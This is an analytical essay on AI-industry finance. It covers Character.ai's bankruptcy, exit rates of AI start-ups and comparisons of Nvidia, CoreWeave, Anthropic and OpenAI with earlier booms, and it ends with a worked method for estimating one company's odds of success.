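The structure also changes who gets the money. Suppose that investors put $200 million into a start-up for 40% of its shares, with a right to recover that sum before anyone else is paid. The founders own another 40% and the staff own 20%. A large company is willing to spend $500 million. It can buy the start-up, or it can pay a $350 million licence fee and give the founders $150 million to join it. If the start-up pays out the whole fee, the results are:

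| | Ordinary purchase | Licence and hire |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $200 million | $200 million |
| Founders | $200 million | $250 million |
| Staff | $100 million | $50 million |
| **Total** | **$500 million** | **$500 million** |

The staff receive half as much, although they keep shares in a company that has lost its founders and spent its fee. In practice, the split depends on negotiation, and the large company may hire many of the staff on good terms.

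Inflection's investors seem to have made a small profit. The press reported at the time that the earliest investors would receive about 1.5 times their money and later ones about 1.1 times. Inflection had raised roughly $1.5 billion, mostly in its last round, so paying everyone at those rates would have cost about $1.8 billion. The licence fee alone could not have covered that, so either Inflection also used money it had not yet spent, or the rates applied to only part of the investment. Inflection continued as a smaller company selling AI to businesses.

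### Character.ai after its founders left

Character.ai let people talk to chatbots that played fictional characters. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in 2023. Press reports put the company's value in the Google deal at about $2.5 billion, so the 2023 investors made roughly 2.5 times their money in less than 18 months. Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars.

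Two years later, on 12 October 2026, Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, according to the court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems and warned that the service would close if nobody made a suitable offer. Families had sued it, claiming that teenagers had harmed or killed themselves after using its chatbots.

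Its costs would have been a serious problem even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration:

| | Average or peak per month |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing costs, January–August 2026 | $7.0 million |
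| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |

Character.ai halved its computing bill, partly by adapting freely available models instead of building its own, but the bill was still larger than its best month's revenue. It also spent about $2.5 million a month on salaries and benefits in 2026. Koebler calls the bankruptcy one of the first dominoes to fall in an AI bubble, but one company with unusually heavy legal problems is poor evidence about the rest. The figures support the narrower point that a popular AI product can cost more to run than its users and advertisers will pay.

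Character.ai also lost its leaders a second time. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, points out that Disney hired its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, in September 2026, along with many of its technical staff. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* that Disney then offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.ai's intellectual property.

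Character.ai announced the results of its auction on 2 December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Disney won its licence for $20 million, and a company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the second bid is cash. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

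The bids total about 2% of what Google paid in 2024, although Google was paying mainly for people. Creditors must be repaid before shareholders get anything. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, and lawyers' fees and any damages would add to that. Anyone who still owned shares in late 2026 will therefore probably get little or nothing, even if the app continues under its new owner.

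### How many AI companies ended up inside another company?

Dongcha Beating found its 914 companies in industry rankings, stock exchange listings, research reports and databases of dead companies. It then traced each company's funding, valuation, founders and fate. By late 2026, 188 of them had closed or lost their independence.

| Year of exit | Companies | Absorbed by another company |
|---|---|---|
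| Up to 2009 | 25 | 60% |
| 2010–2019 | 35 | 83% |
| 2020–2022 | 31 | 77% |
| 2023–2026 | 97 | 70% |
| **All** | **188** | **72%** |

The researchers expected to find large companies absorbing a growing share of failed AI companies, but the figures show no such trend. The earlier periods include so few companies that the differences could easily be due to chance.

The 72% is probably much too high for AI companies in general. Dongcha Beating looked for companies that had mattered in each wave of AI, and a start-up that closed before anyone ranked it or wrote about it is unlikely to appear. In a history of the first AI boom, the journalist Harvey Newquist counted more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired by the end of 1993. The database contains only 25 exits up to 2009, so it must omit most of them. If it lacks 200 companies from all periods that closed without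 a buyer, counting them would lower the share absorbed from 72% to 35%.

The dot-com samples show how much a company's prominence matters. Among companies that closed or were sold, these shares found a buyer:

| Sample | Share that found a buyer |
|---|---|
| 788 dot-coms that asked one fund for money (Goldfarb and colleagues) | 12% |
| 356 listed internet and software companies (Cockburn and Wagner) | 60% |
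| 130 listed internet companies (Kauffman and Wang) | 72% |

The AI figure matches the figures for companies that had grown large enough to go public. An unknown start-up's chance of being acquired may be closer to that of the 788 applicants, most of which never raised outside money.

Only about 52 of the 914 companies, or 6%, had closed without being absorbed. Many of the 914 are young, and some entered the database because they were already successful, so 6% is not a useful failure rate for new AI companies. Companies missing from the database affect the funding figures less, because obscure start-ups raise little money. If the missing self-driving companies had raised an amount equal to 10% of the recorded total, Waymo's share would fall only from 68% to 62%.

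As in other records, shareholders of an absorbed company may have made or lost money. When Hewlett-Packard bought the British data company Autonomy for about $11 billion in 2011, Autonomy's shareholders did well. Hewlett-Packard wrote off $8.8 billion a year later, so its own shareholders paid for much of that gain.

Among generative-AI companies that had exited by late 2026, 19 of the 21 application makers and all six developers of leading models had been absorbed, meaning that they had sold themselves or made a licence-and-hire deal. Six exits is a very small sample. Even if only 60% of such exits were absorptions in the long run, the first six would all be absorptions about one time in 20. These counts also leave out every company still operating, and closures tend to come later than sales, once funding becomes scarce. Funding was not yet scarce in late 2026, as developers of leading models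 in the database had raised $294 billion in the first 11 months of the year, more than three times as much as in all of 2025.

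## How do today's AI companies compare with the leaders of earlier booms?

The companies that supply the AI boom are much stronger financially than most leaders of earlier booms, but some of their largest customers still spend more than they earn. Nvidia resembles Cisco in 2000, but without Cisco's extreme share price. Specialist data-centre operators look more like the telecoms builders that went bankrupt. Model developers, which mainly train and sell large AI models, have no close match in earlier booms.

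| Company | Type | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip maker | August–October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion |
| Alphabet | Cloud provider | 2025 | $403 billion | Net profit of $132 billion |
| Amazon | Cloud provider | 2025 | $717 billion | Net profit of $78 billion |
| CoreWeave | Data-centre operator | 2025 | $5.1 billion | Net loss of $1.2 billion |
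| Anthropic | Model developer | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | Model developer | July–September 2026 | About $10 billion | Operating loss of $13.5 billion |
| Palantir | Application maker | 2025 | $4.5 billion | Net profit of $1.6 billion |

OpenAI is private, so its figures come from press reports. The other companies' figures come from their filings. Alphabet and Amazon earn most of their revenue from businesses other than AI, such as advertising and retail.

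### The autumn fall in AI shares

By late November 2026, several well-known technology shares had fallen about as far from their highs as they did in 2000. Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compared seven of them in the Wall Street Journal:

| Company | Fall from high to end of 2000 | Fall from high to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
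| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |

Mackintosh chose companies from the dot-com era that still exist, so the list is a sample of survivors. Pets.com and many others had lost almost everything by the end of 2000, and including them would make 2000 look worse. The list of seven also leaves out Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, three of the largest companies in the AI boom.

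Shares can keep dropping after a large fall. Someone who bought at the end of 2000 and held until the lowest point of the crash lost about three-quarters of their money on Cisco, more than two-thirds on Qualcomm and more than half on Intel. The S&P 500 had fallen 12% from its high by late November 2026, compared with almost 15% by the end of 2000. But the dot-com crash led to a recession, which helped push shares down again in 2001. Mackintosh points out that no recession has followed the 2026 fall so far.

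Bad news about one AI company can also lower its suppliers' share prices. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and CoreWeave's 12%, partly because of a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

### Chip makers

Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year and kept 56% of it as profit. It forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At the start of 2026 it owed bondholders only about $8.5 billion. Its main rivals are AMD and the cloud providers that design their own chips, including Google and Amazon.

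Like Cisco in 2000, Nvidia sells equipment to every contender and does not depend on any one of them winning, but its shares are much cheaper relative to profit. Nvidia was worth about $3.6 trillion on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 14 times its yearly profit at the latest quarter's rate, while Cisco at its peak cost about 200 times profit. Cisco's buyers needed decades of growth to justify that price. If Nvidia's profit held steady, it would equal about 7% of the purchase price each year, so the low price suggests that many investors expect profit to fall.

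Cisco's sales shrank when its telecoms customers ran out of money, and in 2001 it wrote off about $2.2 billion of parts and equipment it could not sell. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion. The chips and systems Nvidia sold in the latest quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so these commitments would cover more than three years of production at that rate. If orders fell sharply, Nvidia could lose far more on unwanted supplies than Cisco did.

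Nvidia's customers are safer than Cisco's were, though less so than a year ago. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the latest quarter. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, which raised their share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 31% to 44%. Some of these buyers depend heavily on borrowed money.

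### Cloud providers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to other companies and use much of it themselves. They compete with each other, and they also supply model developers, fund them and sell their products. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buy about $121.3 billion of services from Google's cloud. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three companies' cloud marketplaces, although all three offer competing AI products.

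Alphabet and Amazon most closely resemble the established British railways of the 1840s, which were already profitable but kept building to avoid losing traffic to rivals. In 2025 Alphabet spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment, and Amazon spent about $130 billion. Alphabet's profits were not enough to fund its plans. In June 2026 Google announced that it would raise $80 billion for its AI expansion (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

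A railway company that built a bad line had no other business to pay for it. Alphabet has advertising and Amazon has retail, and at the end of 2025 each had less long-term debt than it earned in a year. Both could probably survive a severe AI bust, but their shareholders could still earn a poor return on hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres, much as GM's shareholders did on its investment in Cruise.

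### Specialist data-centre operators

CoreWeave borrows money to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out. It owed around $20 billion at the end of 2025, about four times that year's revenue, and Microsoft accounted for roughly two-thirds of its sales. OpenAI and Meta have also signed large contracts with it. Its rivals include Nebius, Oracle and the large cloud providers, some of which are also its customers.

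CoreWeave closely resembles the telecoms builders in its heavy debt, few customers and single line of business. But they laid fibre long before anyone needed it, while CoreWeave usually signs a customer before it builds. These contracts protect CoreWeave only if its customers can pay, and one of them, OpenAI, pays partly with money from investors.

A bust could also leave CoreWeave's lenders with less than the telecoms lenders had. Fibre can carry traffic for decades, with newer equipment at each end, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. A buyer of a bankrupt data centre would still get the building and its electricity supply, which are scarce and last much longer than the chips.

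Oracle combines the two types. It has a profitable software business that began in the 1970s, but it owed more than $100 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from it. Oracle's debt and dependence on one customer may help explain why, by November 2026, its shares had fallen much further than those of most large software companies do in an ordinary downturn.

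### Model developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, largely because it spent $5.0 billion on computing power at short notice. Anthropic said this costs significantly more than buying it under long-term contracts.

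Anthropic's net losses are misleadingly large. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss it reported for the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. When the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used during those six months.

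More than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic over $1 million in the year to September, and the five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's main rivals are OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Anthropic's largest obligation is about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The contracts run for up to about two decades, so payments would average around $45 billion a year, two-thirds of current yearly revenue, though they will probably be uneven. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), a draft prospectus in September had shown $518 billion of computing commitments that Anthropic largely could not cancel. The two totals may not cover the same contracts, but the commitments clearly grew very quickly.

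On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising more money than any previous initial public offering. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so people who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. By 4 December the shares were at about $120, 45% above the offer price, which valued the company at roughly $2.2 trillion.

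Those shares give outside investors little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Anthropic must also balance shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is growing more slowly and losing much more money. Its annualised revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. It had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal forecast. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion, or about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue.

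*OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI had expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. It puts the projected cash outflow at $45 billion for 2026, 80% more than OpenAI had expected in January, and $40 billion for 2027. OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after lowering both figures, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026). Still, more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and a source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

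People often compare these companies with Amazon during the dot-com boom:

| | Amazon, end of 1999 | Anthropic, late 2026 | OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $26 billion | $2.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Value divided by yearly sales | 16 | 32 | 25 |
| Sales compared with a year earlier | 2.7 times | 12 times | Not published |
| Cash and similar assets | $0.7 billion | $131 billion | $130 billion |

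Amazon's sales are for all of 1999, while the other two companies' figures are recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's cash figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and excludes the November share sale. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is close to running out of cash, whereas Amazon might have run out in 2001. OpenAI's $130 billion would last more than three years at next year's expected rate of cash use, but it could run out sooner if the company's losses grow or its contracts require larger payments.

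The comparison is less encouraging for people buying shares now. Amazon was worth about $440 million when it listed in 1997 and about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2025. Anthropic was already worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price. If it became as valuable as Amazon, its founders and earliest investors would have made gains like those of Amazon's first shareholders, but someone who bought in December 2026 would gain only about 14%.

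Customers can also switch models more easily than Amazon's shoppers could find another shop with the same range and delivery. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, helped by the popular GPT-6, then stalled after customers disliked GPT-6.2. 虎嗅网 reports that the newer model took 5.9% of spending by software developers who pay to use models in their own products, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. In this respect, AI model makers are more like the radio makers of the 1920s, when market leaders could fall within a few years.

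### Application makers

Application makers build products on top of AI models, usually for a particular task. Most are private and do not publish accounts. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue when investors valued it at $29.3 billion in November 2025. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and businesses, is listed, profitable and free of debt. At the end of 2025 its shares were together worth more than 90 times its yearly sales, so even a very successful business could disappoint its shareholders.

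Companies that build applications on AI models resemble dot-com start-ups in their number and variety, but many charge customers from the beginning. They also have an unusual problem with suppliers, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell them models and compete with them for the same customers. OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor and later reversed the decision. A company that can switch between models is safer, but each use of a model still costs money. Character.ai's computing bill exceeded its revenue even after it adapted free models. An ordinary website, by contrast, could serve an extra visitor for almost nothing.

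### The case that history understates these companies

Many dot-coms were worth billions of dollars before they had significant sales. eToys was valued at about 257 times its 1999 revenue, a multiple eight times as high as Anthropic's in December 2026. Anthropic is also growing much faster than Amazon was. On this view, a base rate taken from the dot-coms includes too many companies that hardly had a business.

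Revenue makes survival more likely, but it does not guarantee a good return for shareholders. The British railways of the 1840s also had paying customers and profits, but their shares collapsed. Some AI revenue may be less secure than it looks. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules.

Warren and Gildea offer a broader measure. They estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to open over the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year. If today's yearly cost is 100, these figures imply that it will rise to about 385 in two years:

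| Yearly growth in revenue | Revenue after two years | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 143 | 37% |
| 30% | 242 | 63% |
| 64% | 385 | 100% |
| 100% | 572 | 149% |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 110% in the past year, so growth of 64% is possible. But the industry would have too many data centres if demand grew more slowly than the companies planned. They could then cancel chip orders that Nvidia has not yet delivered, which would shift some of their losses to Nvidia and its suppliers.

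The 143% figure is good evidence that companies are using the data centres they have built, but weaker evidence that the final users are willing to pay for them. If infrastructure revenue includes the rent that model developers pay for computing, as the name suggests, some of it comes from investors. When OpenAI pays a data-centre operator while losing money, the operator records real revenue, but OpenAI's customers have not covered the cost.

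AI companies also have richer backers than most earlier start-ups did. In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion in OpenAI, which was by then several years past the age at which a dot-com would have had to support itself. Such backers can keep a company going through a long shortage of outside funding, but they can also lose patience, as Ford and Volkswagen did when they closed Argo AI.

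The most unusual argument is that AI, unlike railways, is speeding up its own development. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic kept most of the strongest evidence out of the published version.

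Earlier that month, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan that depends on this acceleration. In his account, the company expects AI to do more and more of the work of improving AI, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Faster progress could put the leader so far ahead that no competitor can catch up, and bring it profits far beyond anything in the historical record. It could also make profits disappear sooner. If rivals can match a new model in two months instead of a year, the model's developer has only two months to charge a high price. Nordhaus found that competition usually passes most of the gains from innovation to customers, and faster imitation would strengthen that effect. METR measured the speed of progress at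 one company and did not estimate who would profit from it. The prospect of faster progress is a good reason to widen the range of possible outcomes, but a much weaker reason to raise the expected return on a particular company's shares.

### The case that history still applies

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, the economist Storm (2025) argues that more than $5 trillion of planned data-centre investment cannot pay off. He expects customers to pay too little for unreliable products, Chinese competitors to force prices down, and shortages of labour, electrical equipment and grid connections to delay construction. He also argues that making models larger has almost stopped improving them.

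Storm's claims about the technology have held up poorly. Models have become much more capable since December 2025, and businesses have paid far more for them than his argument suggests. But his financial arguments do not depend on the models failing, and several still matter.

How long chips remain useful affects whether a company that borrows to buy them can repay the loan. If a company borrows $1 billion to buy chips that earn $300 million a year after running costs, they bring in $1.8 billion over six years, enough to repay the loan with interest. Over three years they bring in only $900 million, less than the loan. Cloud companies usually assume in their accounts that servers last about five or six years, while Storm thinks better chips could make them obsolete in two or three.

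The evidence so far favours the cloud companies. Anthropic was paying extra for computing power at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, which would be strange if the market were full of unwanted older chips. But older chips earn good money during a shortage, when every chip is in use, so their owners will find out what they are really worth only when supply catches up.

Another concern is that suppliers help pay for their customers' purchases. In the telecoms boom, equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, then lost both the loans and the sales when the customers failed. Nvidia has agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, which uses large numbers of its chips. It also owns part of CoreWeave and agreed in 2025 to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion.

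Chip leases can spread the risk further. In June 2026, Augment Pulse described a plan to fund chips for Anthropic with about $35.5 billion of notes that would stay off the company's balance sheet. The chip company Broadcom would protect some lenders if the chips were worth less than expected. Nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. Under such an arrangement, a fall in chip prices could hurt Broadcom just as its new orders were disappearing.

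Nvidia can afford such deals much better than Lucent could. Its $30 billion investment in OpenAI is less than half its profit for the latest quarter, and the large cloud companies that buy most of its products are also profitable. Circular financing therefore seems more dangerous for the smaller operators and their lenders than for Nvidia, although Nvidia's shares would probably fall if those customers stopped buying.

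Cheap competition could reduce profits even if demand remains strong. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the best closed ones, and Amazon released its first in early December 2026. Customers who don't need the best model can use one of these and pay only for computing. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the loss has been small so far. Customers have evidently been willing to pay more for better models, but that could change once cheaper ones are good enough for most work.

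The biggest winners may also be companies that have not yet gone public or even been founded. When the dot-com boom peaked, Google had not listed its shares and Facebook did not exist. Today's leaders have some protection that Yahoo lacked, because training a leading model costs billions of dollars and requires scarce chips, which keeps most newcomers out. Application makers are less protected than model developers because starting an application company takes much less money. But if AI makes research and programming much cheaper, a future competitor may need fewer people and less money than Anthropic did.

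Paul Kedrosky, an investor and writer, compares AI with earlier building booms that caused heavy losses even though the canals, railways or cables were often useful later. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (2026), he argues that most Western bubbles grow out of government policy, technology, property or credit, and that AI unusually combines all four. Perhaps only the railway boom is comparable. The combined result can be bad even when everyone involved acts sensibly. For example, a cloud provider builds because its rivals are building, and a bank lends because the cloud provider has signed a contract.

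Kedrosky's four causes are useful for finding weak points, but they don't show how likely a bust is. He gives no failure rate for booms with all four, and almost any large construction boom involves property and credit. Someone who looks for these causes after a bust will usually find them.

Kedrosky also admits that he failed to foresee how closely AI would become tied to government, and that this would make the boom more fragile. Share prices in the weeks before he wrote gave some support to that view. Taiwan's main share index, which depends heavily on chip makers, fell by a record number of points amid uncertainty about American data-centre policy after the midterm elections, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). Governments can also prolong a boom by supporting companies they consider strategically important. That might save the companies and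 their lenders without recovering the losses of shareholders who bought at the peak.

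## How can the odds of one AI company be estimated?

An estimate for one company should start from how often similar companies succeeded, then allow for what is unusual about this one. The company's price implies odds of its own, so an investor can compare the two. The method has seven steps:

1. State the outcome and the date.
2. List the companies that looked similar at a past date.
3. Find out what happened to all of them, including those that failed or found a buyer.
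4. Work out the base rate.
5. Adjust it for evidence about the company.
6. Compare the result with the odds that the price implies.
7. Write the forecast down and score it later.

Dogwood is a hypothetical model developer that investors value at $2 trillion, a little less than Anthropic's valuation in early December 2026. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume it pays no dividends and issues no new shares.

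### From a question to a base rate

A forecast about Dogwood can be checked later if it answers a specific question, such as whether the company will be worth at least $8 trillion in ten years. That value would quadruple its shareholders' money, a return of about 15% a year. The question "Will Dogwood succeed?" is too vague, because its technology could succeed while its shareholders lose money.

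The forecaster then needs companies that looked like Dogwood at the time, meaning large, fast-growing technology companies with high share prices. An old index or magazine ranking is a good source, because its compilers did not know which companies would become famous. The starting dates should follow a rule, such as the end of every fifth year. March 2000 stands out only because prices collapsed afterwards, so a cohort that starts then will make the odds look too poor.

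Suppose the list contains 50 companies with these results:

| Fate after ten years | Companies | Quadrupled shareholders' money |
|---|---|---|
| Still listed | 25 | 8 |
| Acquired | 15 | 2 |
| Failed | 10 | 0 |
| **All** | **50** | **10** |

The forecaster assumes that shareholders of the acquired companies put the proceeds into the whole stock market for the rest of the ten years. The base rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Counting only the companies still listed would give 32%.

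These figures are invented, but 20% is not too pessimistic. In Bessembinder's data, fewer than half of the largest American companies beat the market over a decade, and returning 15% a year is usually much harder than beating the market's long-run average of about 10%.

Even professional researchers have trouble finding complete lists. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) examined whether Yahoo could plausibly earn 33% a year on its shareholders' capital for 15 years. Of 2,969 companies with at least 15 years of unbroken records, 35 (1.2%) had averaged more than that. Pastor and Veronesi warned that this figure suffers from survivorship bias.

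### Adjusting for evidence about the company

The adjustment is easiest with odds. A 20% chance means one success for every four failures, or odds of 0.25. For each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (share of winners with this feature ÷ share of other companies with it)

Suppose that Dogwood's revenue tripled last year, and that 60% of the winners on the list had grown that fast, compared with 30% of the others. The odds double to 0.5, which is a 33% chance. Dogwood has also signed large computing contracts that it cannot cancel. If 40% of the winners and 50% of the others had signed similar contracts, the odds fall to 0.4, a 29% chance.

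A feature that is equally common among winners and losers, such as the heavy early losses of both Amazon and eToys, should not change the estimate. The forecaster should also treat rising revenue, new customers and enthusiastic investors as largely one piece of evidence, to avoid counting the same fact twice.

### The odds in the price

If p is the chance of winning, W the value of a winner after n years, L what a loser is worth in today's money and r the yearly return that investors require, then:

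price = p × W / (1 + r)^n + (1 − p) × L

p = (price − L) / (W / (1 + r)^n − L)

At a required return of 10% a year, $8 trillion in ten years is worth $3.08 trillion today. Suppose that losing would leave $0.2 trillion in today's money. The implied chance of winning is then (2 − 0.2) / (3.08 − 0.2), or 62%. Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Change to the assumptions | Implied chance of winning |
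|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Investors require 8% a year | 51% |
| Investors require 12% a year | 76% |
| A winner is worth $6 trillion | 85% |
| A winner is worth $12 trillion | 41% |
| Losing leaves nothing | 65% |
| Losing leaves $1 trillion | 48% |
| New share issues leave today's holders with 80% of a winner | 79% |
| Winning takes 15 years | Over 100% |

If the result is over 100%, even certain success would not justify the price. Investors who raise the required return to allow for failure count that risk twice, because p already includes it.

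On the original assumptions, the forecaster's 29% estimate makes Dogwood worth about $1.04 trillion, roughly half its price. The forecaster should check whether $8 trillion is a sensible value for a winner before deciding that the shares are too expensive. The average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, cost about 25 times its expected yearly profit in August, according to Fortune (2026). To be worth $8 trillion at that multiple, Dogwood would need a yearly profit of $320 billion. If it kept 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of almost $1.1 trillion.

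Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, made a similar estimate for Anthropic in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026). He calculated that to justify a price of $2 trillion with the same profit margin and required return, Anthropic would need yearly revenue of about $1.2 trillion if the AI market matures in ten years, or almost $2 trillion if it takes 15.

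### Recording and scoring the forecast

Recording a forecast with its date and reasons guards against hindsight bias. *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, by Excess Returns, reports that Damodaran, who was already following the market in 1999, said Amazon's success was not obvious then, though many people now believe they would have picked it.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A lower score is better. If Dogwood loses, a forecast of 29% scores 0.08 and one of 62% scores 0.38. If it wins, they score 0.50 and 0.14. One result cannot show which forecaster is better, so comparing them takes many forecasts.

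Ten years is also a long time to wait, so a forecaster can add questions with earlier dates, such as whether Dogwood's revenue will double next year. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) suggests watching whether AI use keeps growing quickly and whether businesses become productive enough to justify their AI spending.

Forecasts about a company's business and forecasts about its shares need separate scores. Late in 2025, Damodaran calculated in *Trillion Dollar Market Caps* that Nvidia would need yearly revenue of about $590 billion by 2030 to justify its $4.3 trillion value, and he thought that unlikely. A year later, Nvidia's revenue had grown much faster than his calculation required and was running at about $463 billion a year, but its market value had fallen to $3.6 trillion.

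### When investors price every rival to win

Suppose Dogwood has three rivals, each also priced at $2 trillion, and the same assumptions apply to all four. Each price implies a 62% chance of winning, so together they imply about 2.5 winners. If the market has room for only one winner, the four companies are worth $3.7 trillion today, less than half of their combined price of $8 trillion. An investor who looks at only one of them could easily miss this, because a 62% chance may seem reasonable for a single strong company.

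Cornell and Damodaran argue in *The Big Market Delusion* (2020) that markets that look enormous repeatedly attract overconfident founders and investors. The founders are too sure they will win the market, the investors are too sure they can pick the winner, and both pay too little attention to competitors. A few of the companies may deserve their prices, but the group as a whole is overpriced.

Companies encourage this reasoning when they advertise the size of their market. Anthropic put its market at $30 trillion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*. Bankers estimated xAI's at $22 trillion, a figure Damodaran called "more hallucination than estimate". Even if such a figure were right, every rival could quote it, so it is no reason to prefer one company over another.

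Cornell and Damodaran use cannabis shares as an example. In October 2018, when Canada legalised the drug, the ten largest listed cannabis companies were worth more than $48 billion, over 20 times their combined revenue. Damodaran (2019) reports in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* that cannabis shares lost more than half their value within about a year.

Another of their examples relied on a market forecast that proved too low. In August 2015, Damodaran worked out how much revenue each listed online advertising company would need in 2025 to justify its share price. The total was $523 billion, more than his optimistic forecast of $466 billion for the whole market. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, together sold roughly $490 billion of advertising in 2025. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion, far more than the $129 billion it had needed. Adding up the revenue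 that all the rivals need is a useful check, but the result depends on a forecast of the market's size, which can be badly wrong.

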